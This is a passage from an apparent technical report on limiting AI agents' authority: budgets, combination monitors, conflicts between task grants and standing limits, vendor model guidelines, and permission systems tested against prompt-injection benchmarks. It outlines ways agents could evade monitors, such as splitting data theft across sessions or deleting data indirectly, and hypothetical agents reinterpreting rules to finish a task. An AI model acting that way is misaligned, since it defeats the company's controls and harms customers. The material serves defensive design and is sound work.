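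In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested child agents working in parallel on one budget. They overspent in all 30 runs when nothing locked the balance between the check and the deduction, and in none of 30 runs with a lock. Khan also catalogued 63 confirmed incidents of agents exceeding their budgets, drawn from public reports about 21 software frameworks, and found the problem with parallel agents in 11 catalogue entries. Because Khan searched for failures, the catalogue doesn't show how common they are.

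Khan's cautious default method tied up roughly four to six times what a call actually cost, and a better estimator reduced the median to about twice the actual cost. The guarantee also excludes reasoning models whose providers charge for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover. This is a serious exclusion for agents doing difficult work, and a company using such models also needs a limit on the provider's side.

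Dividing the budget in advance avoids a shared balance. In *Concordat* (2026), a programming system for agents, whatever a parent gives to a child comes out of the parent's own allowance. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $50 could "give" a child −$20 and end up with $70. The developers fixed this in the next version. But a divided budget can leave one sub-agent with $25 it doesn't need while another can't afford a $30 purchase.

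Neither method protects the company's $200 daily limit if it works only within a ticket, since five tickets of $50 come to $250. Wei and Xiong therefore add a budget for the principal that carries over from task to task. Each payment by the maintenance agent would then have to fit within what remains of both the ticket's money and the day's $200.

### Allowed steps that add up to a forbidden effect

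Checking actions one at a time can also miss harm that comes from combining them. For example, the maintenance agent might read an error log that contains customer records and then send it to the outside analysis service. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) treats harm from combinations of authorised actions as one feature that distinguishes attacks on agents from attacks on chatbots.

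An ideal monitor would work out everything the agent could bring about through any series of permitted actions and compare it with B. No program can do this in general, because the permitted actions may include running arbitrary code, and the monitor would then have to solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop. Zhang and Zhang suggest overestimating what the agent could bring about, which means refusing some harmless work. They describe a case in which an agent adds a permitted software package and then makes a permitted change to a configuration file, and the two together open a network connection. They call this compositional drift and regard it as the main problem their model leaves unsolved.

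Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, takes a more limited approach and lists the combinations that an agent must not carry out. A scope S consists of permitted resources R, permitted types of action A, permitted classes of data D and forbidden combinations X. Two scopes combine as follows:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The permissions intersect, while the lists of forbidden combinations are combined into one. This is consistent with the intersection rule if we treat each side as allowing a set of whole histories instead of single actions, because a history that both the company and the ticket allow must avoid every combination on either list.

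A monitor records the types of action the agent has taken and refuses any new action that would complete a pair on a list of forbidden pairs. Muruaga proves that this prevents every forbidden outcome, assuming that each one requires at least one listed pair. For such an outcome to occur, the agent would have to complete a listed pair, but the monitor would have refused the second action. The proof also requires that the list stay fixed during the session and that the monitor consider actions one at a time, since two sub-agents acting simultaneously could otherwise complete a pair between them.

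Muruaga tested the method on three collections of simulated attacks. Across 544 data-theft attempts from the InjecAgent collection, the monitor reduced the success rate from 100% to 0%, but the rate rose to 39.9% when one pair was missing from the list. The monitor stopped 340 of 400 attacks in the Agent Security Bench collection. Muruaga also simulated a fully compromised model by inserting an attacker's tool call directly into an agent's work on AgentDojo, which covers office work, banking, travel and messaging. Attempts to send data or money out succeeded 75 to 100% of the time without the monitor, depending on the category, and none succeeded with it.

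These are strong results for a mechanism that doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack, but they apply to attacks whose combinations Muruaga had listed. The monitor also interfered with legitimate work. Across 949 pairings of a user's task with an attack, it lowered the agent's task completion rate by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person approving the actions that needed approval. The coarse categories may be one reason. A ban on the pair "read customer data" and "send outside" applies in either order, so an agent that has sent a harmless message can no longer open a customer's record unless the task's declared purpose lifts the ban in advance.

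An attacker can also avoid the forbidden pairs by reading a confidential file, writing its contents into another file and sharing that file internally, so Muruaga added longer, ordered sequences to catch this. It is harder to catch an agent that reads data in one session and sends it in the next, because the monitor starts each session with an empty record. For example, the maintenance agent could save part of the log to a shared folder under one ticket and send the folder to an outside service under another. To stop this, the company would have to label the log as customer data and keep the label on every copy and summary. Zhou and Zhang survey other systems that check an agent's history, and note that these can enforce a rule only across the calls they observe.

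### Duties

Some standing rules require an action instead of forbidding one. Suppose the company's rule is "notify the owner whenever you restart a server", and the ticket requires the agent to write a test report. The agent has to do both, so duties combine by union. Intersecting the two lists would leave nothing, because no duty appears on both. Wei and Xiong apply this to delegation, where passing a task to a sub-agent can remove permissions or add obligations, but not the reverse.

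A monitor that allows or refuses actions can enforce a duty only by requiring it before another action the agent tries to take. Wei and Xiong define obligations as facts, such as a completed review, that must hold before an effect is released. Muruaga's monitor applies this to record-keeping by refusing an action if it can't reach the store where it writes the record. The company could likewise require the agent to notify the server's owner before the restart.

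This doesn't work for a duty that arises afterwards, such as reporting whether the restart succeeded. The monitor could refuse the agent's next action until the agent has sent the report, but an agent that has finished its work has no next action to refuse. Having the harness send the report would be safer.

Intersection can also remove a permission that a duty requires. If the ticket doesn't let the agent send messages, the agent can restart the server but can't notify the server's owner. It would then break the company's rule even though all its actions were inside the ceiling. The ticket system should therefore check that B includes the effects the agent's duties require before the agent starts. If any are missing, it can refuse the ticket or assign the duty to another part of the system.

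## When a task grant contradicts a standing limit

One evening the maintenance company's online service stops taking orders. The engineer on duty opens a ticket for the agent that reads "do whatever is needed to restore service". The agent finds that the table of customers' orders in the production database is damaged. The quickest repair is to delete the table and let the software create an empty one, but the agent is never allowed to delete production data.

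A monitor that applies the intersection rule would refuse the deletion. But someone must first decide what the limit and the ticket each cover, and the rule gives the same result whoever wrote the ticket, even if that person is entitled to change the limit. If the limit exists only in the company's written instructions, no monitor checks it, and the model has to decide how the limit and the ticket apply together.

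### Real and apparent conflicts

Many apparent conflicts disappear on closer reading. Lupu and Sloman (1999), in *Conflicts in Policy-Based Distributed Systems Management*, studied the rules that administrators write for large computer networks. Each rule has a subject (who acts), an action and a target. A permission and a prohibition conflict only if they overlap in all three. The engineer's order names neither an action nor a target, so whether it overlaps with the limit depends on what "whatever is needed" means.

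The agent may not need to delete the damaged table, even if that is the quickest repair. It could rename the table, which keeps its contents, and load last night's backup in its place. This would restore the service even if it took 40 minutes instead of five, and the engineer's order did not authorize deletion.

Even a ticket that plainly allowed the deletion would not force the agent to break the limit, because an agent can leave a permission unused. But a duty to restore the service can conflict with the limit. If the disk is too full to hold the backup until the damaged table is deleted, the agent cannot both restore the service and keep to the limit. Lupu and Sloman list this clash, between an obligation to act and a prohibition on the same act, as a distinct type of conflict.

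The agent might also argue that the limit does not apply because a table the service can't read is no longer production data. This could be correct, but specialists can often recover records from a damaged table, and the agent would be interpreting the rule in the way that lets it finish its task. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks the model to be especially careful before concluding that a safeguard or boundary does not apply in a given case.

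Lupu and Sloman built a tool that searches a set of rules for overlaps before the rules take effect. A similar tool could warn the company about a ticket that names the orders table. It could not predict the full disk, since neither the limit nor the ticket mentions disks. The agent will therefore encounter some conflicts mid-task.

### Four rules of precedence

Lawyers have long used three maxims to settle conflicts between laws. *Lex specialis* gives precedence to the more specific law, *lex posterior* to the later one and *lex superior* to the one from the higher authority. Access-control systems often let any prohibition override any permission instead, as AWS does with explicit denials.

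The rules give different results depending on what the order says and who gives it. Suppose the disk is full and the agent receives one of three orders: the general order from the engineer, "delete the damaged orders table" from the engineer, or the same specific order from the head of data, who is entitled to change the limit. The table shows whether the agent may delete the orders table in each case.

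| Rule | Engineer: "do whatever is needed" | Engineer: "delete the damaged orders table" | Head of data: "delete the damaged orders table" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition wins | No | No | No |
| More specific rule wins | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Later rule wins | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Higher-ranking source wins | No | No | Undecided |

The company presumably wants the answers no, no and yes, and none of the rules gives all three.

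Letting the prohibition override the permission is simple and errs on the side of keeping data. Lupu and Sloman object that this prevents a permission from making an exception to a general prohibition. The head of data would have to repeal the limit to get one table deleted.

Giving precedence to the more specific rule is meant to allow such exceptions. Lupu and Sloman favour a version based on groups, in which a rule for a subgroup overrides a rule for the larger group that contains it. This works well when one rule covers only cases that the other also covers. But the engineer's general order covers any action on one evening, and the limit covers one action on every evening, so each covers cases the other doesn't. If the engineer names the table, the order becomes the more specific rule and takes precedence, even though the engineer has no right to change the limit.

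Letting the later rule prevail makes sense when the same person issued both, because the later one probably reflects a change of mind. It works badly between a standing limit and a task grant, because the grant is nearly always later and so would override almost any limit it contradicted. Lawyers make an exception when the later law is general and the earlier one is specific. That exception might preserve the limit against a grant to do "whatever is needed", but not against one that names the protected table.

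Ranking the sources stops the engineer in both cases. It doesn't settle the case of the head of data, whose order has the same rank as the limit, so a second rule is needed to break ties. The ranking must also be reliable. Lupu and Sloman considered giving every rule a numerical priority and warned that the results easily become inconsistent when several administrators assign the numbers. Ranking by who is entitled to change a rule avoids the numbers, but the agent must then be able to establish that a message really comes from the head of data, and a sentence in the ticket claiming so is not enough.

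A workable combination for the maintenance company would compare rank first, with the higher-ranking rule prevailing. If the ranks are equal, the prohibition would stand unless a later order names the forbidden act.

### Permission and the mere absence of a prohibition

The requirement to name the act depends on a distinction that the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright drew in *Norm and Action* (1963). An act is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it. It is strongly permitted if, in addition, an authority has considered it and decided to allow it. When a new kind of act becomes possible, nobody has considered it yet, so at first it can only be weakly permitted.

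The agent needs both senses of permission, so its actions must fall within the intersection L ∩ G. L contains every effect that the standing limits do not prohibit, so the company permits those effects weakly. G contains the effects that the engineer has granted, which is strong permission. If the limit in the full-disk case mentioned only live data, an agent that treated weak permission as sufficient could delete the company's old backups to make room.

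It is less clear whether "do whatever is needed" gives strong permission for any particular act. If permission required the engineer to have considered each act individually, the phrase would grant nothing, and the agent could not even restart the server. People who give broad orders usually expect them to cover the ordinary steps toward the goal, but are much less likely to have considered an act that destroys customers' records. It therefore seems sensible to infer permission for steps that are routine and easy to undo, and to require more explicit words as the possible damage grows.

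OpenAI has adopted a similar rule in its Model Spec, the published guidelines for its models' behaviour. According to *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the version of 29 October 2026 requires explicit and specific permission for large side effects. These include burdens on the user well beyond what the request naturally implies, and harm to other people that exceeds social norms. The engineer's order is explicit, but it is not specific about deleting anything.

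### OpenAI's ranks of instruction

The Model Spec settles conflicts mainly by rank. Every rule in it has one of five levels of authority, and so does every instruction from OpenAI, a developer or a user:

| Level | Who sets the rule | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody during a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, for example by product or by the user's age | Only OpenAI |
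| Developer | The business that builds on the model, or a default in the Spec | The developer |
| User | The person using the product, or a default in the Spec | Users and developers, by saying so |
| Guideline | A default in the Spec | Users and developers, even by implication |

The two lowest levels differ in whether permission can be implied. In an example from the October 2025 version, a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing, although the user never mentioned swearing (OpenAI, 2025). User-level defaults, such as truthfulness, can be overridden only by an explicit instruction. OpenAI's reason is that people rely on these defaults, and an explicit instruction makes any departure visible. Text from tools, web pages and quoted documents has no authority unless a higher instruction grants it, so an agent would treat an error message recommending that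 it delete the table as information, not an order.

For the damaged table, whether the company's limit holds depends largely on who entered it and in which field. If the company put it in the developer's instructions and the engineer writes as a user, the limit outranks both of the engineer's orders. If the limit is only an earlier message from the engineer, it has the same level as the engineer's later messages, and in the October 2025 version the later message takes precedence.

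That version also covered conflicts between two root rules, in which case the model should do nothing. This suits rules that are mostly prohibitions, since doing nothing satisfies every prohibition. It would work less well as a general policy for the maintenance company, because doing nothing during an outage also causes damage.

For agents, OpenAI added a requirement that the model and the user share a clear scope of autonomy. The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what side effects are acceptable (such as money spent or data accessed) and when the agent must stop and ask. The agent may not go beyond it even if that seems to be in the user's interest. If the task can't be done within the scope, the agent tells the user and seeks approval from the user or developer who set it. Because the scope is subject to the ranks, the engineer could approve a third file but not the deletion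 of the table. OpenAI also prohibits certain high-risk activities, including acquiring resources and creating sub-agents, unless an applicable instruction, such as one in the task, explicitly authorises them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor and found the ranks fundamentally unchanged. However, the principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects moved from root level to user level, so users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted the change but noted an AI model's assessment that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. The change gives the maintenance company a reason to write its own rule about side effects into the developer's instructions, where an engineer in a hurry cannot waive it, rather than depend on the supplier's default.

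Under the new version, models also may not get around a prohibition through delegation or indirect action. An agent that may not delete the table may not ask a sub-agent to delete it, or set the table's retention period to zero so that the database empties it overnight. OpenAI also added a root-level rule that models must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct or stop them. If the head of data halts the repair, the agent may not carry on, even if a ticket authorises the work.

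Two examples in the new version concern instructions that a user gave earlier. In the first, which 日本時事新聞 describes, a user once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and now wants a chocolate cake. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model either places the order without asking or flatly refuses. The model should ask whether the user intends an exception or would like to wait before deciding. If the later message always took precedence, the model would order the cake. OpenAI instead has the model check whether the user remembers the limit, which takes little effort and would also be a reasonable response to the engineer, if the engineer had set the limit.

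The other example comes from KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article in a German trade publication. An agent has standing permission to pay bills automatically, but asks before paying a bill whose bank details have changed. The permission's wording covers this payment, but the user gave permission assuming the money would go to the same account as before.

These rules describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

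### Anthropic's constitution and Microsoft's draft code

Anthropic relies less on ranks and more on the model's judgment. Its constitution gives most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (the businesses that deploy Claude) and then to users, but this order is not strict. Operators can restrict or expand Claude's default behaviour within Anthropic's policies. They can let users do the same, but cannot give users more trust than operators have. For the maintenance agent, the company is the operator, so it could specify in its instructions that the head of data may authorise a deletion and that engineers may not.

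When an operator's instructions conflict and one is more cautious, Anthropic wants Claude to lean towards the cautious one. Claude should also examine a request to unlock a behaviour more closely than a request to be more careful. This is a mild form of letting the prohibition win. It treats wrongly deleting the table as a worse mistake than wrongly keeping it, because deleting it may lose the data, while keeping it wastes time.

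Nobody can waive Claude's hard constraints. They cover extreme cases such as help with weapons capable of mass casualties, attacks on critical infrastructure and attempts to seize illegitimate control over society. Anthropic frames them as restrictions on Claude's own actions rather than goals to promote, so Claude can always satisfy all of them by declining to act. Deleting a company's orders table is far less extreme, so Claude would have to weigh the company's instruction, the engineer's order and the harm to customers, with particular caution because the action is destructive. The constitution states that reporting a task as impossible is much better than subverting a safeguard to complete it.

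Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).

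Microsoft ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and the completion of its task. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail a task rather than work around the rules. A task grant therefore cannot waive human control, however urgent the task. In the full-disk case, the agent would have to leave the service down and report why. The rule binds only the model, so it would still allow the head of data to change the company's limit and let the agent try again.

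### The case for limits that no task can lift

An outage is a good argument for breaking a rule, but letting an agent break rules for good arguments is risky because it usually can't check whether they are true. The engineer's message might be honest, but an attacker who wanted the orders table gone could write exactly the same one. OpenAI tells its models not to let a lower-ranking message change how they interpret a higher-ranking rule, whether the message contains a bare command, a clever argument or a claim that thousands of people will die. Otherwise, anyone could unlock an action by making such a claim.

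Urgency also impairs the judgment of honest people. The company had time to consider what customers would lose when it wrote its limit, whereas the engineer wrote the order while the service was failing and may not know that the table contains anything worth recovering. A fixed limit lets the company's earlier decision override the engineer's order. It also means the agent doesn't have to judge whether an outage is serious enough to justify an exception, which different runs of the same model might decide differently.

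However, whoever writes a limit cannot foresee every case. Suppose the table contains only copies of records stored elsewhere, and pharmacies use the service to order medicines. Keeping to the limit would then prolong a harmful outage without protecting any data. OpenAI keeps its own hard rules few, partly because so many different people build on its models. It imposes rules that could limit intellectual freedom only where it thinks nearly all of those people need them.

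Rigid limits can also backfire. An engineer who loses an evening to a pointless refusal may run the next repair from a personal account that can delete anything. That bypasses the limit on deletion and every other limit on the agent's account. Overly narrow scopes can lead to frequent requests for confirmation, which OpenAI warns could train users to approve everything, weakening approval prompts as a safeguard. Models also sometimes refuse requests the right person has authorised, and a strict limit creates more situations where this can happen.

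Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different limits. A limit that no task can lift is justified when the harm it prevents would be permanent and legitimate exceptions are rare. The limit on deleting production data meets both conditions, at least where no tested backup exists. The $200 daily spending limit doesn't, because overspending by $100 is a small and usually recoverable loss, and emergencies that cost more than $200 are easy to imagine. The company would do better to let the manager on call raise the spending limit for the evening than to make it absolute, which might lead engineers to charge repairs to their own cards.

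### Exceptions and amendments

A person may still be able to change a limit that no task can lift. The head of data can amend the limit or grant an exception to it. An amendment replaces the limit for every later task, for example with "never delete production data less than a year old". An exception leaves the limit in force and allows one act, such as deleting the orders table tonight.

In terms of the intersection L ∩ G, an amendment replaces L with a new set, L′. An exception adds a small set of effects, E, for one ticket only. The agent's effective authority on that ticket becomes

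(L ∪ E) ∩ G,

while the next ticket starts again from L ∩ G. The ticket must still grant the deletion, so E alone permits nothing. And E must come from someone entitled to make exceptions. If the engineer could write it, the expression would allow everything in G, and the limit would have no effect on the engineer's tickets.

The people who can grant exceptions to a limit need not be the people who can change it. The company could let the on-call manager approve the deletion of one named table after checking that a backup works, while only the head of data can change the limit itself. Armed forces divide authority in a similar way in their rules of engagement. This division answers much of the complaint about rigidity, because someone who can approve an exception is available when the service fails.

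Some exceptions should be written into the limit itself. A rule such as "Never delete production data unless a tested backup exists and the manager on call has confirmed the table's name" needs no waiver in an emergency, because the agent either meets the conditions or doesn't. This form also suits access checks. On AWS, an explicit denial overrides any permission, so adding a permission to the agent's account won't allow the deletion. An administrator has to add a condition to the denial or remove it. An administrator who removes it for one deletion may forget to restore it, and the limit would then stay lifted without anyone having decided that it should.

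An agent can make the same mistake in its memory if it records "deleting damaged tables is allowed" after the repair, because it may apply that note to the next damaged table. KIberblick reports that under the October 2026 Model Spec, a model should not store a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user asks it to, and inferred preferences never override explicit instructions of the same or a higher rank. The maintenance agent's record should therefore include the table's name, the ticket number and who approved the deletion.

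Repeated exceptions can weaken a limit even when each is properly approved. If the manager on call has allowed a deletion in nine of the last ten outages, engineers will expect approval, and the manager may give the next request little thought. The head of data should then either amend the limit to cover the usual case or find out why the tables keep breaking.

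## Turning a task into a bounded grant

The rules for combining limits and grants take the grant G as given. In practice, an engineer or a customer writes a sentence, such as "fix the failing tests" or "transfer $100 to Bob", and software has to turn it into a set of effects that a monitor can check.

### From "make transfers" to "transfer $100 to Bob"

Many web services authorise agents through OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a user's account without the password. OAuth divides access into scopes, each covering certain kinds of action. A bank can therefore ask the user only whether the agent may make transfers, and if the user agrees, the agent may send any amount to anyone. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a gap between an operator ("transfer") and an operation (the operator plus the amount and the recipient).

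Finer scopes do not solve the problem. The bank could offer "transfer up to $500", but it would need a separate scope for every combination of amount and recipient. No scope could express "pay a quarter of my credit card balance", because nobody knows the amount until the agent has looked up the balance. The bank could instead ask the user to confirm every call, but Sharma and colleagues expect that users who are asked this often will switch on automatic approval.

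A standing spending cap doesn't help much either. If an agent may never spend more than $500 at a time and the user asks it to pay $100, the task grant covers only that $100, and the agent still may not pay $499.

### How PAuth works out the operations

Sharma and colleagues' PAuth system treats a task as authorising exactly the operations needed to carry it out faithfully. Suppose a user writes, "If the balance of my Citi credit card is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account."

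1. The user signs the text, so that the agent can't alter it, and the agent's software sends it to both banks.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The model sees the task and the descriptions of the available tools but no outside data, so a malicious web page cannot reach it. Nobody runs the program.
3. Ordinary software extracts the parts of the program that determine each call the bank should expect. The result is called a slice. If b is the balance that Citi reports, Chase's slice permits a transfer of b/4 to the Citi account, provided that b > 1,000.
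4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which records the number and the call that produced it.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that the balance exceeds $1,000, calculates 1,200/4 = 300 and makes the transfer.

If an attacker persuades the agent to send $301, or to send the $300 to John, the call does not match the slice, and Chase asks the user about that transfer. The user never has to confirm the balance or work out the amount.

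PAuth does not trust the agent at all and should remain secure even if malware controls the agent. It assumes that each server's model translates the task correctly, each server reports its own data truthfully, and the user reads the task carefully before signing it. It also assumes a secure connection and a genuine user interface. Each bank sees the text of the task, which may reveal more than the user would otherwise have told it.

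Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them from AgentDojo. For each task, they also issued calls that a faithful agent would not make, which changed an amount or recipient, used an unnecessary tool or skipped a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 of these calls. When the task descriptions spelled out every detail, it let all 100 tasks through without asking the user. With the original wording, it let 71 through and asked the user about the other 29, which left something open, such as which channels a new colleague should join.

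The perfect score therefore applies to tasks that someone has already made precise. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) objects that slicing a task can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may request a broader slice than the user intended. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem, which an agent can reduce by restating the task and letting the user confirm it. This works for a bank transfer, but nobody could write the program for "fix the failing tests" in advance.

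They also argue that translation errors will nearly always block a legitimate call rather than permit a harmful one, because a faulty rule would permit an attacker's payment only if it happened to match the attacker's amount and account. This is convincing for a wrong account number but less so for a missing condition, since a slice without "over $1,000" would permit a payment the user had ruled out.

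### Three systems that need less from the services

PAuth requires each service, or a trusted proxy in front of it, to check slices. Three other systems place their checks between the agent and its tools.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) keeps OAuth's scopes and looks for the smallest set that covers the agent's plan. The agent first submits the calls it intends to make, and MiniScope uses each service's public documentation to determine which scopes allow them. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can grant too much. Suppose a plan needs calls a and b. Scope X allows a and one other call, scope Y allows b and one other call, and scope Z allows a, b and one more. Going call by call selects X and Y, which together allow four calls, although Z alone covers the plan and allows only three.

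MiniScope therefore treats the choice as an optimisation problem. Let x_v be 1 if it selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and let c_v be the scope's cost, which depends on how many calls the scope allows. MiniScope minimises

Σ c_v x_v

on the condition that at least one selected scope covers each call in the plan. It then asks the user to approve any new scopes, holds the user's real credentials itself and checks every call the agent makes. In a test on made-up requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack, proprietary language models that chose the scopes themselves reached 70 to 83% optimality, and open models reached 20 to 34%.

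MiniScope treats the model and the services' responses as untrusted, but assumes that the user's decisions can be trusted and that tools behave as documented. If a planted email tells the agent to delete a message, the new plan needs full access to the mailbox, so the user sees a suspicious permission request. If the email instead changes the recipient of a reply, the scope stays the same and the user sees no new request. MiniScope doesn't prevent this second kind of attack, which PAuth was designed to stop.

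*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes Conseca, which can also restrict the recipient. Before the agent starts each task, a language model writes a policy for it. The model is given only the user's request and context the developer has marked as trusted, such as the date and file names. When Alice asks an agent to answer her urgent work emails, the policy allows emails from Alice to addresses at her company if the subject line contains "urgent", and it forbids deleting anything. Ordinary code then checks each command against the policy, which a hostile email can't change even if it misleads the agent.

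Conseca depends on the model's understanding of what Alice wants and on the developer's choice of what to trust. That choice is harder than it looks because, as Tsai and Bagdasarian point out, even an email address can be long enough to contain instructions.

The Conseca test was small, with 20 office tasks on a Linux computer. The agent completed 12.0 tasks on average with Conseca, 14.0 with no policy, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. The test also included a planted email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails.

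Progent, from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, also has a language model write the rules, but lets it revise them as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that decides logical formulas, compares each new policy with the old one. If C(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a revised policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

C(P′) ⊆ C(P).

Any other revision needs approval. An attacker may fool the model that writes the policy but cannot expand the agent's authority without the approver's consent. Progent trusts the user's original request and whoever approves the expansions.

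On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The software approved every expansion automatically in these runs, so the results mostly reflect how well the model wrote policies. On AgentDojo, 2.5% of attacks succeeded when the policy stayed fixed from the start, and none succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion.

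Progent can also enforce standing rules. It checks the standing policy first and applies the task policy only to calls that the standing policy neither allows nor forbids, rather than intersecting the two. Standing prohibitions therefore always hold, but so do standing permissions that the task doesn't need. The task policy can also allow a call that the standing policy leaves open, so the algorithm doesn't guarantee Shi and colleagues' claim that the combined policy never allows more than the standing policy does.

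| System | How it sets the scope | Finest limit | What it trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAuth | A model at each service translates the task | One call with its exact values | The translation, each service's own data, the user's reading of the task |
| MiniScope | A solver covers the agent's plan | An OAuth scope | Documentation, the user's approvals |
| Conseca | A model writes rules once, from trusted context | A call with patterns for its values | The model's grasp of the task, the choice of trusted context |
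| Progent | A model writes rules and revises them | A call with conditions on its values | The user's request, whoever approves expansions |

All four use ordinary code to check the calls. Except in MiniScope, a language model decides what the code should check for.

### How well models judge what a task needs

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* introduces AuthBench, which tests this judgment on 120 realistic command-line tasks. (PAuth's designers use the same name for an unrelated test.) Given an instruction and the environment, a model must list the files the agent may read, write or execute. Human reviewers checked the reference answers, and the benchmark also tests whether the task and various attacks succeed when the agent is limited to the model's list.

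Leading models often left out permissions that the task required and granted others that it didn't, including some for sensitive files. Making the models stricter or more generous overall would fix one error and worsen the other. Extra reasoning didn't help either, because it made each model err more consistently in one direction, with some producing permission lists that were too broad and others producing lists that were too narrow.

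Splitting the job into two steps worked better. The model first simulates the task and lists everything it might need, then reviews the list and removes any entry it can't justify. Success on sensitive tasks rose by up to 15.8% among the models that had been too strict, and attacks succeeded less often against every model tested.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) studies an easier version of the problem, in which the model picks from a fixed list of 15 permissions. The agent receives a permission only if its department's role includes it, a classifier predicts the task needs it, and no company rule forbids the resulting combination. The data consist of 600 task descriptions for a fictional company with six departments. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of them and compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose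 model, on the other 100.

| Classifier | Tasks with a needless permission | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Small trained model | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |

Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for real use: fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a needed permission, and precision should be at least 0.90. No setting of either model met both conditions.

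The reduction in exposed authority was still large. Noyan weighted each permission 1, 2 or 3 by risk, for a total of 31 points. Limiting agents to their department's role removed 27.9% of the total, and adding the small classifier at its recommended setting raised this to 84.4%. These figures include needed permissions that were removed, and 23% of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. But only 0.53 of the 4.85 points that an average task kept were unnecessary.

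The rules against combinations had no measurable effect, because the classifier's output never contained a forbidden pair. When Noyan removed the classifier, the rules cut the ceilings of three departments by 11.5 to 13.6%, but also blocked 6 to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. A department's role often contained both halves of a forbidden pair when the task used only one. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would have been allowed if the rules had been enforced only when the agent tried to use the second half, which is when Muruaga's monitor checks.

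All 600 descriptions were of legitimate tasks, so the test did not measure what happens when an attacker edits the description. Noyan also found that much of the remaining error came from how the permissions were defined. Permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the risk from needless grants. It covers both harmless tables and confidential records, so even a better classifier could not grant access to one without the other.

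### Why there may be no smallest grant

A more basic difficulty is that when permissions bundle operations, a task may have no single smallest sufficient grant. Let T be the operations a task requires and M(F) the operations that a grant F allows. The grant is sufficient if T ⊆ M(F). It is minimal if no other sufficient grant allows only a proper subset of M(F). If T = {a} and a service offers only two scopes, one allowing {a, b} and the other {a, c}, both are minimal, and neither allows a subset of what the other allows.

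Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, used the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish to measure how often a task has several competing minimal grants. The rate was between 29.8 and 33.3% for Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft's business services, depending on the type of authorisation, and 3.2% for Google. Xu generated the tasks from the way each company groups its operations, so the rates don't measure how often deployed agents meet such tasks in their work.

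In one example, an agent needs to read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, and either of two scopes would be enough. The first allows 286 methods across 10 services, including some that change BigQuery data. The second is read-only but allows 565 methods across 27 services. MiniScope compares scopes by counting methods, so it would favour the first, which would let the agent change data when its task is only to read. A company worried about leaks might prefer the first scope, while one worried about damaged data would want the read-only scope.

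Official risk ratings often don't determine which permission to grant. Microsoft rates the risk of its permissions from 1 to 4. One task can be done with a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses where a program can request an operation) or with one that reaches 11, and both are rated 4. In the two main types of authorisation, the ratings tied for 67.4% and 74.4% of such pairs.

Xu also asked six leading models to choose from lists that contained both minimal and larger grants. The models picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures: the number of operations, write operations and services, and the administrative powers granted. So a benchmark that checks only whether a grant is minimal can give a poor choice a perfect score. Xu recommends that systems show the alternatives to whoever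 approves the grant. An engineer may not know which scope is smallest, but can probably judge whether it matters more to stop the agent from writing or from reading other services.

### Planning inside the grant

MiniScope finds the smallest set of scopes for the plan it receives, so an agent that submits a wasteful plan gets a broad grant. Under the condition from Zhou and Zhang, A(π) ⊆ G, the agent first looks for a plan π whose needs fit the grant it already has. With standing limits included, the condition becomes

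A(π) ⊆ L ∩ G.

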